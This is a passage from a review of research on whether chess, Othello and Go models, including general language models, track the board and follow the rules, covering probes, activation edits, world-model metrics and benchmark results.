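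The larger model therefore uses at least part of the board that the probe reads, but it made legal moves less often after the edit (92.0%) than on the original boards (99.9%). One reason is that the edit was imprecise, since deleting the pawn on c2 also made the other pawns harder for the probe to read. When Karvonen adjusted the edit's strength separately for each position, he could get legal moves about 98% of the time. Models trained on other chess data may differ. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) found that the boards read by probes had no causal role in most of their models.

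#### Random openings

Karvonen also started games from positions that followed 20 random moves. The larger model's score against Stockfish fell from 69.6% to 16.7%, and the smaller one's from 49.6% to 15.7%. The scores from the normal start are slightly higher than in the table because he limited Stockfish's search differently. Karvonen found evidence for an explanation other than the natural one, that the models could not handle the unfamiliar positions.

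The models learned to predict human moves. Weak players move differently from strong ones, so estimating the players' skill improves the predictions, and after 20 random moves the best prediction is that more poor moves will follow. A linear probe on the larger model distinguished players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a probe on an untrained network. When Karvonen applied a similar probe to 4,000 games with random openings, it classified 99.4% of them as games between weak players.

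To test this, he averaged the model's activity over 2,000 games between strong players, subtracted the average over 2,000 games between weak players, and added the difference to the model's activity during play. From the normal start, this raised the larger model's score only slightly, from 69.6% to 72.3%. After random openings, it raised the larger model's score from 16.7% to 43.2% and the smaller model's from 15.7% to 31.3%.

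The edit added no information about the position or the rules, so the model must already have been able to play many of these positions better than it did. A senseless move by a sequence model can therefore be an accurate imitation of a weak player. KataGo's senseless moves need a different explanation, because it was trained to win. The edit restored only part of the score. It is hard to tell how much of the remaining gap reflects confusion, since 20 random moves may also leave the model in a losing position.

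### Many local rules

Probes and edits show that the network represents the board and that this representation affects its moves, but not how the network computes it. In 2024, researchers in a training programme led by Nanda tried to find out whether Othello-GPT used a short general procedure, such as replaying the game and flipping the trapped discs after each move. Their best guess was that it used many separate rules, which they called a "bag of heuristics".

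Under one such rule, when a player has moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, the network shifts its estimates for B4, C4 and D4 towards one player's colour. This is often right, because discs between two others tend to get flipped. But the rule ignores the colours of the discs on B4 and C4, so it also applies when it should not. Other rules then shift the estimates back, sometimes correcting them only in later layers.

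The researchers found similar rules for choosing moves. In Othello, 1,036 patterns of discs can make a move legal, and 610 neurons responded almost perfectly to small groups of these patterns. Most of these neurons made the matching move more probable, but those in the last layer made it less probable, which perhaps evens out the probabilities of the legal moves. Other neurons responded mainly to the number of moves played, which helps prediction because corners are never legal in the first few moves but often are later.

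A network that combines rules like these can be right in almost every ordinary game and still fail in positions where several of the rules are wrong at once. That could explain why 0.01% of moves were still illegal, but the researchers had not yet checked whether the errors occurred in such positions. They also could not rule out that the network had a more general procedure alongside the rules.

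Othello-GPT's eight layers are also a reason to expect local rules, whatever the network has learned. Each disc's colour depends on earlier flips, which depend on flips before them, so replaying a game takes up to 60 steps in sequence. The network cannot take that many steps before producing a move, so it has to do much of the work in parallel, and even an exact procedure run in parallel can look like many small checks. Better evidence against a general procedure is that individual rules give wrong answers that other rules have to correct.

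### Same board, different moves

If a model tracks the board correctly, its later moves should depend on the position and not on how the game reached it. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into two measures, which a small game can illustrate. The game has two columns that each hold up to three discs. A move is the number of a column, and it is illegal only if that column is full.

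| Moves so far | Discs in column 1 | Discs in column 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 0 |

Both columns have room in all three cases, so any next move is legal, and checking the next move does not show whether a model has counted the discs.

The first measure, compression, tests whether a model allows exactly the same continuations after lists that lead to the same board, such as "1, 2" and "2, 1". The second, distinction, tests whether its output differs correctly after lists that lead to different boards, such as "1, 2" and "1, 1". Here the difference shows up only two moves later, because playing column 1 twice more is legal after "1, 2" but illegal after "1, 1". Distinction has two parts, recall and precision. Recall is the share of continuations legal after only one of the lists that the model also allows after that list but not the other. Precision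 is the share of differences in the model's output that match real differences between the boards.

A model needs to do well on both compression and distinction recall. One that always gives every column the same probability has perfect compression, because it treats identical boards alike, but its distinction recall is zero. Vafa and colleagues calculate that in a game with seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs, this model would choose a legal move in more than 99% of positions without storing anything about the board.

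They applied the measures to both versions of Othello-GPT:

| Training games | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Random | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The compression score of zero may make the model look worse than it is. The researchers counted a continuation as allowed only if the model gave each of its moves a probability of more than 1%, and they counted a single mismatch among 30 sampled continuations as a failure. A model trained on good play will give many legal moves less than 1% because they are bad. Two move sequences that lead to the same board may also suggest players of different strength, as in Karvonen's chess models, and an accurate predictor of human moves should then make different predictions after each.

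Another of their experiments avoids this problem. The researchers let each model play games using its most probable moves, but at every turn, with some probability, they replaced its move with a random legal one, which they called a detour. They then counted the games in which every move was legal.

| Chance of a detour at each move | Championship version | Random-game version |
| --- | --- | --- |
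| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 66% | 99% |
| 10% | 5% | 97% |
| 25% | 1% | 97% |

The championship version made no illegal moves when the researchers didn't interfere, although it had chosen illegal moves about 5% of the time in Li and colleagues' test. The moves it rated most probable presumably kept it in familiar positions. The researchers then added detours, in which they replaced the model's move with another legal one. With a 1% chance of a detour at each move, about 45% of 60-move games would contain at least one, and 34% of the games included an illegal move. Most games with a detour therefore probably led to an illegal move. The random-game version still performed well even when the researchers always substituted the legal move that it rated least probable.

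The two versions differ in both the kind and the number of their training games, so the Othello results alone don't show which difference mattered. The same researchers' experiments with taxi routes help separate the two. They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, where an illegal move is a turn into a street that does not exist. Each model learned from 2.9 million shortest routes, 31 million nearly shortest routes or 91 million random walks.

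All three models chose legal turns almost every time. But distinction recall was only 0.20 for the model trained on the shortest routes and 0.24 for the one trained on ten times as many nearly shortest routes, compared with 1.00 for the one trained on random walks. The variety of the data therefore seems to matter more than the amount, although the random-walk set was also the largest. The random-walk model still scored only 0.50 on compression. A probe correctly read the current location from the shortest-route model 91% of the time, so a model can score poorly on distinction even when a probe is accurate.

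### Learning a new task

Othello-GPT, when trained on random games, formed an internal board that researchers could read, that the network used, and that stayed reliable after detours. These tests all concerned legal moves, the task the network had been trained on. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* whether such a network also relies on the board when it learns something new.

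The researchers invented tasks in which each Othello board had a random label of 0 or 1. They trained a copy of the network on 100 labelled move lists, looked at the labels it gave to other lists, and repeated this with 100 different tasks. No single answer is correct for a board whose label the network has not received. But if the network relies on the board, lists that lead to the same board should get the same label, and lists that lead to different boards should often get different ones. The researchers scored each tendency on a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect.

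| Transformer | Same board, same label | Different boards, different labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not trained on Othello | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Trained on 20 million games | 0.70 | 0.62 |

Training on Othello left the first score almost unchanged and lowered the second, even though the transformer's top moves were legal at least about 90% of the time. In four other kinds of network, the same training raised the first score but again lowered the second. The test lists were all openings of at most ten moves, so the result may not hold for later positions. The result also depends on how the networks learn from a few examples, because a network could represent the complete board and still learn a new task without using it.

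The researchers found a similar gap in a model of planetary orbits. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, but when they trained it further to predict gravitational forces, its predictions implied a different and meaningless law of gravity for each sample of solar systems.

For Othello, the researchers proposed that the networks group boards by their legal moves. Two different boards can allow exactly the same moves, and a network that only has to predict legal moves gains nothing on that turn by telling them apart. All five kinds of network treated different boards more alike when their legal moves were the same, which supports this proposal. The researchers also trained one network to write out the whole board. Its boards often contained mistakes, but their legal moves frequently matched those on the true board.

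As in the two-column game, a network's mistake about the board can stay hidden for several turns. If the network treats a black disc as white, its moves will still be legal as long as that disc doesn't affect which moves are allowed. The illegal move comes later, when the disc's colour matters.

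## General language models at the board, 2022 to 2026

General language models learn mostly from web pages, books and code, and chess games are only a small part of their training data. Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, users posted games in which it castled through its own pieces and brought captured pieces back to the board. Chat models still make such moves. *A Harness for LLM Chess*, a 2026 blog post on Lichess, describes a video in which ChatGPT made a rook appear from nowhere and captured one piece through another. The post attributes such errors mainly to bad prompting. Several tests partly support this, because the same model can do much better or worse depending on how it receives the position.

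### The completion model that outplayed the chat models

In September 2023, people noticed that a new OpenAI model, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, played far better chess than ChatGPT. The model continues a text instead of replying in a conversation, so a user can give it the start of a game record and let it write the next move. The computer scientist Mathieu Acher tested it against Stockfish for his blog post *Debunking the Chessboard* (2023) and estimated its strength at about 1750 Elo, the level of a decent club player. On the Elo scale, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91%.

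Acher found illegal moves in 16% of the model's games. If it made 40 moves per game and its errors were independent, that would be about one illegal move in 230. GPT-4 was more capable in most other respects, but its chess was more brittle.

Some people suspected that OpenAI had secretly connected the model to a chess engine, but an engine's code would have prevented the illegal moves. In 2024 the blogger Dynomight tried other explanations, including that OpenAI's training data contained more and better chess games than the data behind open models. OpenAI researchers have disclosed that GPT-4's data included games between players rated at least 1800. The training data cannot be the whole explanation, since the chat version of GPT-4 still played badly.

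Dynomight therefore suggested that chat training makes the skill harder to bring out. GPT-4o, a later chat model, played better when prompted to repeat the whole game before choosing a move. Repeating the game adds no information, so the model must already have been able to play better than it did in an ordinary chat. Karvonen's edit to his chess models also suggested that a model can be capable of better play than it normally shows.

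Chat models improved quickly on single positions. In *How well can LLMs solve chess puzzles?*, a spring 2024 test of 1,000 puzzles, GPT-4 solved 19.5% and chose an illegal move in 18.3%. GPT-4o solved 50.1% and chose an illegal move in 12.7%. Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, solved 7.2% and chose an illegal move in 46.4%.

### Failing to beat a random player

In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) objected that much of the early evidence came from a few models and idealised prompts. They had more than 50 models play full games as Black against an opponent that played random legal moves.

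Their set-up gave the models a lot of help. On each turn, a model could ask for the current board, ask for a list of all legal moves, or make a move. It had three attempts to give a valid command or move, and up to ten exchanges per turn. If it used these up, it lost the game. It did not receive the earlier moves. A game still unfinished after 100 moves by each side was a draw.

The results differed greatly between ordinary models and reasoning models, which train to write out long working before they answer:

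| Models | Lost by failing to give a valid move or command | Drew | Won by checkmate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 reasoning models, average | 24.4% | 30.2% | 45.4% |
| 29 other models, average | 71.9% | 24.6% | 0.7% |
| o3, medium reasoning | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60.0% | 16.7% | 23.3% |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 version | 0% | 90.0% | 3.3% |

The remaining games were losses by checkmate. The averages leave out more than ten models that lost every game, often because they could not follow the instructions.

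The 71.9% includes games in which a model misspelled a command or kept requesting the board until its turn ran out, so it is not a rate of illegal moves. A model that cannot copy a move from a list has trouble following instructions, regardless of what it has learned about chess.

GPT-4o never lost a game this way, but it won only one game in 30 against an opponent that played random moves, which a club player would beat easily. Its games lasted 195 half-moves on average, close to the limit of 200, so it mostly moved its pieces around without delivering checkmate. It could look up the legal moves at any time, so legality was not the problem.

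Kolasani and colleagues also measured how often models threw away their advantage. They used Stockfish's score in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, and a formula from Lichess:

chance of winning = 100% ÷ (1 + e^(−0.00368 × score))

A move counts as a blunder if it lowers the player's chance of winning by at least 30 percentage points. Blunders made up 31.3% of GPT-4.1-mini's moves, compared with 11.2% for the reasoning model o4-mini at low reasoning effort and 4.2% at medium.

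The formula misses some senseless moves. Losing a queen for nothing in an even position lowers the chance of winning from 50% to about 3.5%, which counts as a blunder. If the player is already 20 pawns ahead, the same loss lowers the chance only from 99.9% to 98.3%. Lopsided positions are common against a random opponent, so a model that gets far ahead can give away pieces without affecting its blunder rate.

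#### With and without the list of legal moves

The researchers then changed the set-up for two reasoning models, both at their low setting. The scores count a draw as half a win:

| Set-up | Grok 3 Mini | o4-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Prompt always includes the legal moves | 68.3% | 93.3% |
| Prompt includes board and legal moves, and the only command is to move | 71.7% | 96.7% |
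| No list of legal moves available | 36.7% | 86.7% |
| Board given as a FEN string | 63.3% | 95.0% |

Each score comes from 30 games and could be off by about 15 points, so the smaller differences may be chance. Grok's 25-point drop without the list of legal moves is probably real. Putting the list in the prompt helped o4-mini, and removing it altogether apparently helped too. In both cases o4-mini benefited from a simpler exchange of commands, and it seems to have been able to work out most legal moves by itself.

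Against Dragon, a chess engine with adjustable strength, o3 at its low setting reached an estimated 758 Elo on Chess.com's scale, slightly above that site's average player.

### Game Arena and ChessBench

Google and the data-science platform Kaggle gave models less help in Game Arena, a public series of contests between AI systems. The series opened in August 2025 with a chess knockout between eight models, according to Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*. Chessdom quotes the organisers as describing the format as text input with "no tools, no move validation".

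The rules allowed retries. *Deep Research Report*, an apparently machine-written summary of the event, says a model lost the game after four failed attempts at a move. By its account, Kimi K2 lost all four of its games to o3 within eight moves because it could not produce legal moves. Only one of the four first-round matches had more checkmates than forfeits. The weaker models went out early, and The Spectator's column *llm chess* noted that most games overall ended in checkmate. It found the openings sensible but the play after them woeful.

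Grok 4 had looked like the strongest player on the first day, but OpenAI's o3 beat it 4–0 in the final. Grok lost through legal but senseless moves that gave away pieces early in every game.

By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had the highest chess ratings in Game Arena. Kelly (2026) says in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that their written reasoning draws on familiar ideas such as king safety and pawn structure. This reasoning is weak evidence about how they choose moves, because a model can write sensible chess commentary and still pick a bad move.

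#### A score that combines moves and games

Another benchmark, ChessBench, rates models on legality as well as strength. Its scores from July 2026 appear in *ChessBench* (2026), an analysis with the byline Claude.ai, so the figures here are second-hand. The benchmark calls its legality score coherence:

coherence = share of moves that are legal × share of games without an illegal move

| Model | Coherence | Elo |
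| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.915 | 1029 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.890 | 1119 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.810 | 1149 |

Neither share can be above 1, so GPT-5.4 made an illegal move in at most 8.5% of its games. If it made 40 moves per game and its errors were independent, its coherence of 0.915 means about 0.2% of its moves were illegal. For o3, with a coherence of 0.716, the same calculations give at most about 28% of games and about 0.8% of moves.

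The analysis attributes the models' weak play to illegal moves, and the illegal moves to a poor internal model of the board. The table doesn't fit this explanation well, because Gemini had the highest rating but made illegal moves more often than either GPT model. Something besides the rate of illegal moves must account for much of the difference in strength.

The analysis relies most on an experiment in which giving an unspecified version of Claude Opus a list of legal moves raised its share of legal moves from 8% to 73%. This suggests that the model had trouble working out which moves were legal. Even with the list, 27% of its moves were illegal. Copying a move from a list requires no knowledge of the board, so at least some of those errors must come from failures to follow the instructions or format the answer correctly. Such failures may also have contributed to the 8% rate without the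 list, which is far below what Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in a simpler test of common positions.

Ratings from different benchmarks are also hard to compare. An Elo rating is meaningful only within the pool of players that produced it, as noted on the *LLM Chess Leaderboard*. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 1869 on another chess leaderboard in April 2026, 720 points above its ChessBench rating.

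### From common positions to random ones

Full games don't separate familiar positions from unfamiliar ones. To do that, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, put together 1,500 single positions, 500 of each of these kinds:

- Common positions come from well-known openings. Each occurs in at least 1,000 games in Lichess's database of master games.
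- Near-familiar positions arise when each side makes ten random legal moves from the start. None of them is in the database, but they still look somewhat like ordinary openings.
- Randomly built positions have the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares. Many could hardly occur in a real game, but the usual rules apply to them.

Companies keep the training data of their commercial models secret, so the researchers cannot confirm what any of these models learned from. They rely on randomly built positions, which are very unlikely to be in the data because chess has so many possible positions.

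Each model received a FEN string and had to reply with one move and a short reason. It had no list of legal moves, no tools and no second attempt. The researchers used each model's lowest reasoning setting, and also ran GPT-5 at a moderate setting. These are the shares of illegal moves:

| Model | Common | Near-familiar | Randomly built |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8% | 82.4% | 95.8% |
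| GPT-4o | 14.4% | 28.0% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0% | 0% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |
| Leela Chess Zero | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The rate rises from left to right for every language model except GPT-5 with moderate reasoning, which made no illegal moves until it reached the randomly built positions.

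Leela Chess Zero's zeros come from its legal-move filter, and an untrained network behind the same filter would score zero as well.

GPT-3.5 in the table is the chat model. It chose illegal moves in most common openings, although GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct played whole games without one. The two models differ in both training and input, since the instruct model continued a move list while the chat model had to decode a FEN string. The 62.8% is therefore weak evidence of what the GPT-3.5 family had learned about chess.

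Notation also affects the rate of illegal moves. The models wrote every move in two ways, as squares ("g1f3") and in standard notation ("Nf3"). The GPT rows use squares, and the Gemini and Claude rows use standard notation. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning made illegal moves in about 29% of near-familiar positions in standard notation, compared with 21% using squares. Standard notation leaves more room for mistakes because the researchers also counted ambiguous or badly written moves as illegal.

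Claude's illegal-move rate of 72.0% on randomly built positions is also hard to interpret because the researchers limited its answers to 1,024 tokens. It reached the limit in 200 of the 500 positions because it began by reasoning at length instead of giving its answer in the required format. Excluding those 200 lowers the rate to 54.3%, but they may well have been the harder positions, so its true rate without a limit could be higher or lower than 54.3%.

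#### Kings in check

Much of the increase occurs because random placement often leaves the side to move in check. This happens in 54.0% of the randomly built positions, compared with 3.4% of the near-familiar ones and 0.4% of the common ones. A check rules out most moves that would otherwise be legal, so a model that follows the movement rules for every piece but doesn't account for the check will usually make an illegal move.

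In randomly built positions with a check, illegal-move rates ranged from 21.9% for GPT-5 with moderate reasoning to 99.3% for GPT-3.5. Without a check, the rates ranged from 0.9% to 87.8%. Depending on the model, 57% to 97% of illegal moves in randomly built positions occurred in check.

For GPT-5 with moderate reasoning, the two rates combine as follows:

0.54 × 21.9% + 0.46 × 0.9% ≈ 12.2%

If only 3.4% of the randomly built positions had involved a check, as in the near-familiar set, the same two rates would give:

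0.034 × 21.9% + 0.966 × 0.9% ≈ 1.6%

So most of this model's illegal moves reflect a narrow weakness in dealing with a check on an unfamiliar board. The small model that Toshniwal and colleagues trained had a similar weakness.

Checks do not explain the whole increase. In positions without a check, GPT-4o's rate still rose from 32.7% in the near-familiar set to 51.7% in the randomly built set, and every other model's rate rose too. Pleiss and colleagues argue that the rules are the same in every position, so a system that has learned them should not break them more often on a strange board. This is a good argument, but finding a legal move takes more work in some positions than in others. In check, a model has to locate the attacking piece and find a move that captures it, blocks it or gets the king away.

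The FEN strings could also be part of the problem. Common sequences of characters often form a single token, but an unusual FEN string may break into a larger number of less familiar tokens. If so, some illegal moves come from misreading the board. Pleiss and colleagues did not try other ways of describing the position.

#### How good the legal moves were

The researchers also used Stockfish to measure how many centipawns each move lost. When they left out illegal moves, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning lost 26 centipawns per move in common positions, about a quarter of what a player choosing random legal moves would lose. In randomly built positions, none of the GPT models did better than random play at their lowest reasoning setting.

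That comparison is not quite even, because the random player's average covers all 500 positions, while a model's covers only those in which it found a legal move, and these may differ from the rest. Mistakes are also more damaging on a random board, where several pieces may be under attack at once. Leela Chess Zero's average loss was 3.9 centipawns in its best category and 53.7 in its worst, a ratio of about 14. Pleiss and colleagues report that GPT-5 with minimal reasoning lost about 16 times as much on average in randomly built positions as in common ones, counting an illegal move as a loss of 1,000 centipawns. If a strong engine's losses grow by nearly the same factor, the ratio is poor evidence of a weakness peculiar to language models. The illegal moves are better evidence, as Pleiss and colleagues say.

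One of their examples shows both kinds of error. White is in check and has a pawn one step from promotion. The right move is to move the king out of check, after which Black cannot stop the pawn. GPT-3.5 promoted the pawn immediately, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning made a knight capture. Both moves were illegal because they left the king in check. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made a legal knight capture that dealt with the check, but it threw away the win by allowing a queen check that stopped the pawn.

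#### What reasoning bought

Moderate reasoning lowered GPT-5's illegal-move rate from 65.0% to 12.4% in randomly built positions and from 21.0% to zero in near-familiar ones. The model used more tokens on less familiar boards: about 3,400 per common position, 11,800 per near-familiar one and 17,000 per randomly built one.

Pleiss and colleagues nevertheless suggest that reasoning mainly helps a model use what it has memorised. They divide the percentage by which reasoning reduced the average loss by the number of tokens:

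| Positions | Reduction in average loss | Reduction per 1,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Common | 77.2% | 22.5% |
| Near-familiar | 85.3% | 7.2% |
| Randomly built | 64.7% | 3.8% |

The last column mostly reflects how long the model reasoned, so it supports only weak conclusions. No reduction can exceed 100%, so at the 17,000 tokens used in randomly built positions, the maximum is about 5.9% per 1,000 tokens. Even perfect play there would have looked far less efficient than the actual result in common positions. The middle column shows that reasoning helped somewhat less in randomly built positions, but it helped more in near-familiar positions than in common ones, which doesn't fit the idea that its benefit depends on memorised positions.

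The comparison between generations has a similar weakness. Over all 1,500 positions, with moves in standard notation, the share of illegal moves fell from 74.7% for GPT-3.5 to 41.5% for GPT-4o and 33.8% for GPT-5, which Pleiss and colleagues interpret as slowing progress. But GPT-5 used almost no reasoning in that test. With moderate reasoning, and moves written as squares, its share of illegal moves was about 4%.

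### Puzzles for the models of late 2026

The newest results come from Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025), a benchmark that the research group revised in October 2026. It contains 100 positions, each with one best move. Epoch's program generated them from games that began with six random moves by each side, so they resemble the near-familiar positions more than the randomly built ones. The program then removed puzzles whose best move was an obvious capture.

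In Epoch AI's benchmark, a model receives a chess position as a FEN string, without a list of legal moves. It can write up to a million tokens before submitting a single move, and it gets only one attempt. When Epoch published the first version in December 2025, no leading model reached 40%. A year later the best score was 79%, according to Epoch AI's results page *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, which lists that model, from February 2026, at 51%. The two versions of the benchmark are not exactly comparable, but the improvement is too large to be explained by that alone.

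Five human players each tried 20 of the puzzles. The two highest scorers, rated 2400 and 2035, got 75%. AI models scored 5.4 percentage points lower on average on these puzzles than on the full set, so the best model would probably have scored about 74% on them. That would put it roughly level with the best of the five at finding the right move in a given position, though 20 puzzles is a small sample and the humans spent only a few minutes on each.

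The benchmark counts illegal moves as wrong answers, so at most 21% of the best model's answers were illegal, and the true figure is probably much lower. Nobody appears to have published separate illegal-move rates for the models released in autumn 2026, or to have tested those models on the randomly built positions.

### Swapped pieces and rotated boards

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested language models on altered versions of well-known tasks. In the chess task, models judged whether short sequences of opening moves were legal, first from the normal starting position and then with the knights and bishops swapped. GPT-4 was right much more often about the normal game, and it did little better than guessing with the pieces swapped. The pieces still moved in the usual way, so a model that tracked the board and applied the rules should have done almost as well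 from the altered position.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested six newer models by asking them to estimate who was better in about 3,000 positions, then asking again after rotating or mirroring the board or swapping the colours. The rotations used only positions without pawns, because pawns move in only one direction. The other pieces move the same way in every direction, so rotating a board without pawns leaves the true evaluation unchanged.

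GPT-5.1 had an average error of about 362 centipawns on the original boards and more than 2,500 on rotated ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 Turbo were much more consistent. GPT-5.1's larger error on rotated boards is evidence that its estimates depended on where the pieces were in the text or on the board, not only on their positions relative to one another.

Consistency on this test does not by itself show understanding, since a model that called every position even would be perfectly consistent. Song and colleagues call an error of 362 centipawns near-optimal, but that is more than the value of a knight. A model might also have a good reason to judge a position and its left-right mirror image differently, because the two are not always equivalent under the rules. Mirroring moves a king from e1 to d1, where ordinary chess does not allow castling, and swapping the castling rights in the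 FEN string, as the researchers did, doesn't solve this.

The models estimated scores and did not choose moves, so the results do not show how often they would have made illegal moves on a rotated board. The test also included some impossible positions to see whether the models would reject them. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, rejecting 96.0%.

### Language models at Go

Far less has been written online about Go than about chess, and general language models play Go much worse. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mixing Expert Knowledge*, gave models the move lists of 1,000 unfinished games and asked for the next move. They counted an answer as correct if it was one of KataGo's candidate moves, of which there were usually ten.

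| Model | Correct |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before Go training | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.6% |
| o1-mini | 27.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.3% |
| KataGo network imitating human beginners | 67.4% |
| LoGos, a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained on Go | 88.1% |

A Go position has about 250 legal moves, so choosing among them at random would be correct about 4% of the time. Claude and the two reasoning models did clearly better than that but far worse than an imitation of a beginner. All three models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

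The test does not separate illegal moves from bad ones. The most common illegal move in Go is playing on an occupied point, and a model that works from a move list has to keep track of which stones remain after captures. Qwen's score of 1.4% is lower than random legal play would get, which suggests that many of its answers were illegal or unreadable, or that it kept choosing points where good moves are rare.

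Ma and colleagues trained LoGos, a general language model, on ten million Go positions with KataGo's analysis, 100,000 human comments on games, and worked solutions to mathematics and programming problems. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for choosing the moves KataGo rated highest. LoGos reached roughly the level of human professionals at Go while still doing well at mathematics and programming. The other models' low scores therefore come largely from a lack of Go in their training, not from a limit on what this kind of network can learn.

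LoGos learned from KataGo's judgements, so it may also have learned KataGo's mistakes. Positions with large rings of stones would be a good test, since a language model that copied KataGo's evaluations could misjudge these positions even if it had never played against itself.

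## Models trained only on chess, tested on strange positions and by hostile opponents, 2025 to 2026

Researchers who train their own network only on chess know which positions are new to it, unlike those who test commercial language models. Two such studies reached seemingly conflicting results. Mészáros and colleagues found that their network nearly always followed the rules, even on kinds of boards they had excluded from its training. Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 networks and found that none followed the rules reliably against an opponent trying to make them fail.

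### Strange boards

Mészáros and colleagues' network receives the position as a FEN string, assigns a probability to each of 1,968 possible moves and plays the most probable one. Each of its 525 million training positions was labeled with the move Stockfish chose in a twentieth of a second. The last column below shows how often the network's move matched the first choice of a newer version of Stockfish that searched for longer.

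| Test boards | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 57% |
| Puzzles on boards of the excluded kinds | 99.6% | 68% |
| More pieces of one kind than at the start | 97.2% | over 30% |
| Shuffled starting positions | over 96% | about 23% |
| Crowded with knights and rooks | 90.2% | – |

On the crowded boards, the researchers concluded that the network could not adapt its play.

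In a sample of 100 ordinary positions, the newer version of Stockfish chose the same move as the older one only 63 times, so the network's 57% is a good score. Puzzles are easier to match because each has only one good move. Starting positions are harder because many first moves are about equally good.

In the shuffled starting positions, the network's move was among Stockfish's ten best 84% to 88% of the time. Random choice would do almost as well if it excluded one-square pawn moves, which both programs mostly avoided. A player has at most 20 legal first moves, and only about 12 remain without those pawn moves, so a random pick from them would be in the top ten about 83% of the time.

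The opening moves also suggest that the network was repeating a learned pattern. In 959 Chess960 starting positions, it opened by moving the c-pawn or d-pawn two squares 695 times. Stockfish did so 267 times and varied its choice much more with the arrangement of the pieces.

All four illegal moves in the puzzles involved a pinned piece, so the network made an illegal move in about 1.2% of the 342 puzzles that contained a pin. In one, Black's queen could have given checkmate if it had not been shielding its own king from White's queen. The network learned only from Stockfish's best moves, and a checkmate is always among the best moves when it is legal. The small model that Toshniwal and colleagues trained and the language models that Pleiss and colleagues tested also had the most trouble keeping their own king safe.

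The order in which the network learned is better evidence that it picked up general rules. It first learned to move only its own pieces, then to rank a legal move highest on familiar boards, and finally to do the same on puzzles with sets of pieces that never appeared in its training data. Most of this happened in the first million of ten million training steps. The improvement on those puzzles must have come from what the network learned on other boards.

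### Other games on the same board

Mészáros and colleagues also had the network play whole games against the five weakest settings of Stockfish. For Horde they used Fairy-Stockfish, an engine for chess variants, because Stockfish itself can only play for checkmate. The scores count a draw as half a win.

| Game | Legal moves | Score against the engine | Lichess rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard chess | 99.92% | 61% | 1550 |
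| Chess960 | 99.36% | 36% | 1571 |
| Horde | 95.96% | 15% | 1178 |

The network's share of legal moves barely changed from standard chess to Chess960, where the starting pieces are shuffled, but its score fell by 25 percentage points. Its ability to follow the rules carried over much better than its ability to choose good moves.

The Lichess ratings show no such drop. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human players lose the benefit of their memorised openings in Chess960, while Stockfish searches as well as it does in standard chess. The ratings are not a fair comparison, though, because the network faced different opponents. They were rated 1572 on average in standard chess and 2041 in Chess960, and people were the opponents in 14% of the standard games and 57% of the Chess960 games.

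Horde changes the goal as well as the setup, since Black has no king to checkmate. The network won 31 of its 250 games as White and 45 of 250 as Black. (The study's text gives 76 wins as Black, but its results table shows that 76 is the total for both colours.) As Black it captured a lot of pieces, which the researchers take as a sign that it adapted. Capturing is usually good in ordinary chess too, so the network's original training could also explain this play. The network's input doesn't state the goal, and its training rewarded only good moves in ordinary chess, so its losses in Horde don't show that it couldn't learn a new goal.

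In Horde, about 5.3% of the network's moves as White were illegal. White has no king, so none of these moves can have been illegal because they exposed it to check. They must have broken more basic rules, for example by moving a pawn forward onto an occupied square.

In standard games, 0.08% of the network's moves were illegal. The researchers suggest that promotions may be the reason, since 0.29% of the boards on which the network had to move were of the excluded kinds. At the error rate that they measured on boards with extra pieces, this explains only about a tenth of the illegal moves:

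0.29% × 2.8% ≈ 0.008%

Most of the others therefore probably occurred on boards of familiar kinds. The 100% in the first table is consistent with this, because if the network's true rate of legal moves were 99.92%, it would still make no illegal moves in a test of 1,000 boards about 45% of the time.

The network also drew many games by repeating positions. A player can claim a draw when the same position occurs for the third time, but a FEN string does not record earlier positions, so the network could not detect the repetition. On Lichess, 41% of its fast standard games were draws.

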